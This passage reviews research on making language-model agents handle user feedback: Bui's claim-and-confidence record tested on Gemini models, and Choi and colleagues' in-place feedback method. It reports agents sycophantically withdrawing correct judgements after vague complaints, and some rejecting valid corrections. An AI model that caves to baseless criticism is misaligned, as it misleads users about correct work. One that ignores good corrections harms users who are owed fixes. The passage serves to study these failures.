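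Bui tested five Gemini models on eight benchmarks. In the patch reviews, the agent judged whether a fixed piece of code met each requirement, received a complaint that named no fault, and judged again. In a *false reversal*, the agent withdrew a correct judgement that the code met a requirement. On SWE-Together, one of the two patch-review benchmarks, the false reversal rate fell from 28.4% to zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 8.9% to zero for Gemini 4.0 Argon. Across both benchmarks and all five models, false reversals fell from 744 of 6,074 judgements to 1 of 6,130.

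These figures show that the agents followed the rule to keep a confident claim after a vague complaint, but not whether they would have accepted a good complaint.

### Does the record have to come first?

A review of 20 finished reports and calculations tested both the timing and the response to valid feedback. For each model, 15 drafts were right and received a mistaken complaint, while five had a real flaw and received a valid correction. In one control, the agent used the same checklist and rules but wrote the record after reading the complaint. The totals for the five models were:

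| | Right drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No record** | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58 of 100 |
| **Record after the complaint** | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65 of 100 |
| **Record before the complaint** | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89 of 100 |

Writing the record afterwards gave less than a quarter of the benefit. Bui concludes that an agent that has already read the objection writes a weaker record that agrees with the critic.

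But this doesn't show that the agent needs a record. In a separate run on the same reports, agents without a record passed 64 of 100, and agents with one passed 94. Agents simply told to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence passed 92, and those given the most stubborn prompt passed 97. Most complaints in this test were mistaken, which favors stubbornness, but agents with the most stubborn prompt must also have fixed at least 22 of the 25 flawed drafts to pass 97.

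Argon had little to gain from a record. Without one, it resisted all 15 mistaken complaints in the main run and passed 19 of 20 reports. With one, it gave in to one mistaken complaint and passed 18. The difference of one report could easily be chance, but the record still required an extra call to the model.

The record had a clearer advantage in a test on 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where half of the hints were good (they pointed out a real error) and half were bad (they disputed a right answer). Bui averaged the share of bad hints that a model resisted and the share of good hints that it accepted. For the four Flash models tested, this *balanced accuracy* was 57% to 72% without a record and 63% to 79% with one. Prompts that pushed the models harder to keep their answers made them resist more bad hints but also reject more good ones. The simple stand-firm instruction came within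 3 points of the record on every model, and within 1 point on three of them.

### When the record blocks good corrections

On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions, false reversals fell for all five models, from a range of 8.5–17.3% to 3.6–8.3%. But balanced accuracy fell for four of them, and the published figures imply that all five accepted fewer valid corrections. The share of its errors that Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected fell from about 64% to 46%.

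The record lowered pass rates most on financial questions, where the models' first answers were often wrong and more than 70% of replies contained a helpful hint. The four Flash models passed 66% to 74% of the tasks without a record, but only 20% to 52% with one written before the hint. Argon, whose first answers were better, went from 86% to 84%. When the agents wrote the record after the hint, pass rates changed by −8 to +2 points. This fits Bayes' rule, under which these models should have deferred to users who knew more.

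The recorded confidence also can't be used to decide automatically whether to revise a claim. In one version of the patch reviews, the agent had to keep every claim with a confidence of at least 0.75, whatever the reply. Balanced accuracy fell to about 50% for all four models tested, the same as for a model that ignores all feedback.

In coding over several turns, the effect of writing a record depends on whether the work is finished. Four Flash models received both mistaken complaints and valid bug reports while still working. Without a record, they completed 35 of 80 tasks and fixed 56% of the reported bugs. When they wrote a record before every reply, they completed 22 tasks and fixed 39% of the bugs, while false reversals barely changed. Bui attributes the worse results to recording claims before tests have run, which can lock in an unfinished draft. Agents that wrote a record only when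 their overall confidence was below 0.9 completed 29 tasks and used 85% fewer tokens on records.

The record of claims and confidence worked better once the agents had tested and submitted their code. False reversals fell for all four Flash models, in one case from 16.7% to zero, and three of the four ended with more working solutions. Some of the difference in working solutions existed before review. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 9.4% of solutions from agents with a record passed before review and 24.5% passed after, compared with 1.9% and 13.5% for ordinary agents. The agents with a record also more often left their code unedited after a valid report (10 of 25 reports, compared with 4 of 24).

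An agent can also copy vague complaints into the record that is meant to guard against them. In one session, an agent had met all six goals and kept its work after a vague complaint. In its next checklist, it wrote that the work needed revision and cited that complaint as evidence. After another vague complaint, it rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals. A program that builds the record could reduce this risk by accepting only test results and stated requirements as evidence.

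The method also has a version for tasks without a user. The agent finishes a draft, lists the claims it depends on and checks the one it is least sure of before submitting. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points for four models and brought their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy. In a coding test with 30 tasks, the success rate rose from 53% to 73%. However, saving versions of the work and reviewing the changes before submission produced most of that gain without a list of claims.

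Thinking-in-Bets needs no training, and Bui tested it on a wide range of tasks. But Bui used only Gemini models, simulated the users, and chose the thresholds by hand. The method is best suited to vague complaints about finished work that has already passed reliable tests.

### Taking the mistake out of the prompt

A record protects right answers from bad feedback. To help a model act on good feedback, *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes the model's mistake from the prompt. In an ordinary chat, the user explains the problem in a new message, but the wrong answer stays in the prompt and the model may repeat it, as in the Feedback Friction experiments. With in-place feedback, the user edits the faulty passage and deletes everything that depends on it. The model then continues from the corrected text as if the model had written it.

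To test this on a large scale, the researchers had GPT-5-mini play the user. It saw the right answer and described the earliest serious error without revealing the final answer. For the in-place method, it also made the edit. A third condition separated the effect of the edit from that of removing the mistake. Here the model received the same edited text in a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in the prompt. By the end of the exchange, the models had solved this share of the problems:

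| Problems solved (%) | Ordinary feedback | Edited text, old conversation kept | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard** | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| **Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard** | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA** | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| **Gemma 3 4B, GPQA** | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On GPQA's science questions, most of the gain came from putting the correction where it belonged. Continuing from the corrected text without the old conversation added another 1.6 to 8 points across the four comparisons. A careful person might achieve larger gains, because GPT-5-mini made a suitable edit only 40.6% of the time in a check of Gemma's MATH-hard solutions.

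The researchers used logic puzzles to see where the gains came from. In ordinary conversations, the models kept more than 90% of their correct entries from one turn to the next, but got worse at accepting corrections and working out what followed from them. With in-place feedback, they accepted more corrections in later turns and were better throughout at fixing entries that the feedback hadn't mentioned. They still sometimes overwrote a correction when they returned to the same part of the puzzle.

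All the feedback in these tests was based on the correct answers, so the tests don't measure how well models resist bad advice. There is reason to expect little resistance, because with this method the model doesn't decide whether to trust the feedback. A mistaken edit becomes part of the model's own text, and any correct passage it replaced is gone. In-place feedback therefore suits users who can recognize a mistake and know how to fix it.

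For such users, in-place feedback can save effort as well as computation, since the model rewrites only what comes after the edit. Choi and colleagues had 15 people with experience of writing research papers revise summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated in-place feedback above ordinary feedback on all five measures, with the largest difference in fatigue. They rated a mixture of the two highest, and some described using ordinary messages to restructure a summary and direct edits to fix details. To offer in-place feedback, a developer needs an interface that lets the model continue from edited text, which most commercial providers don't supply.
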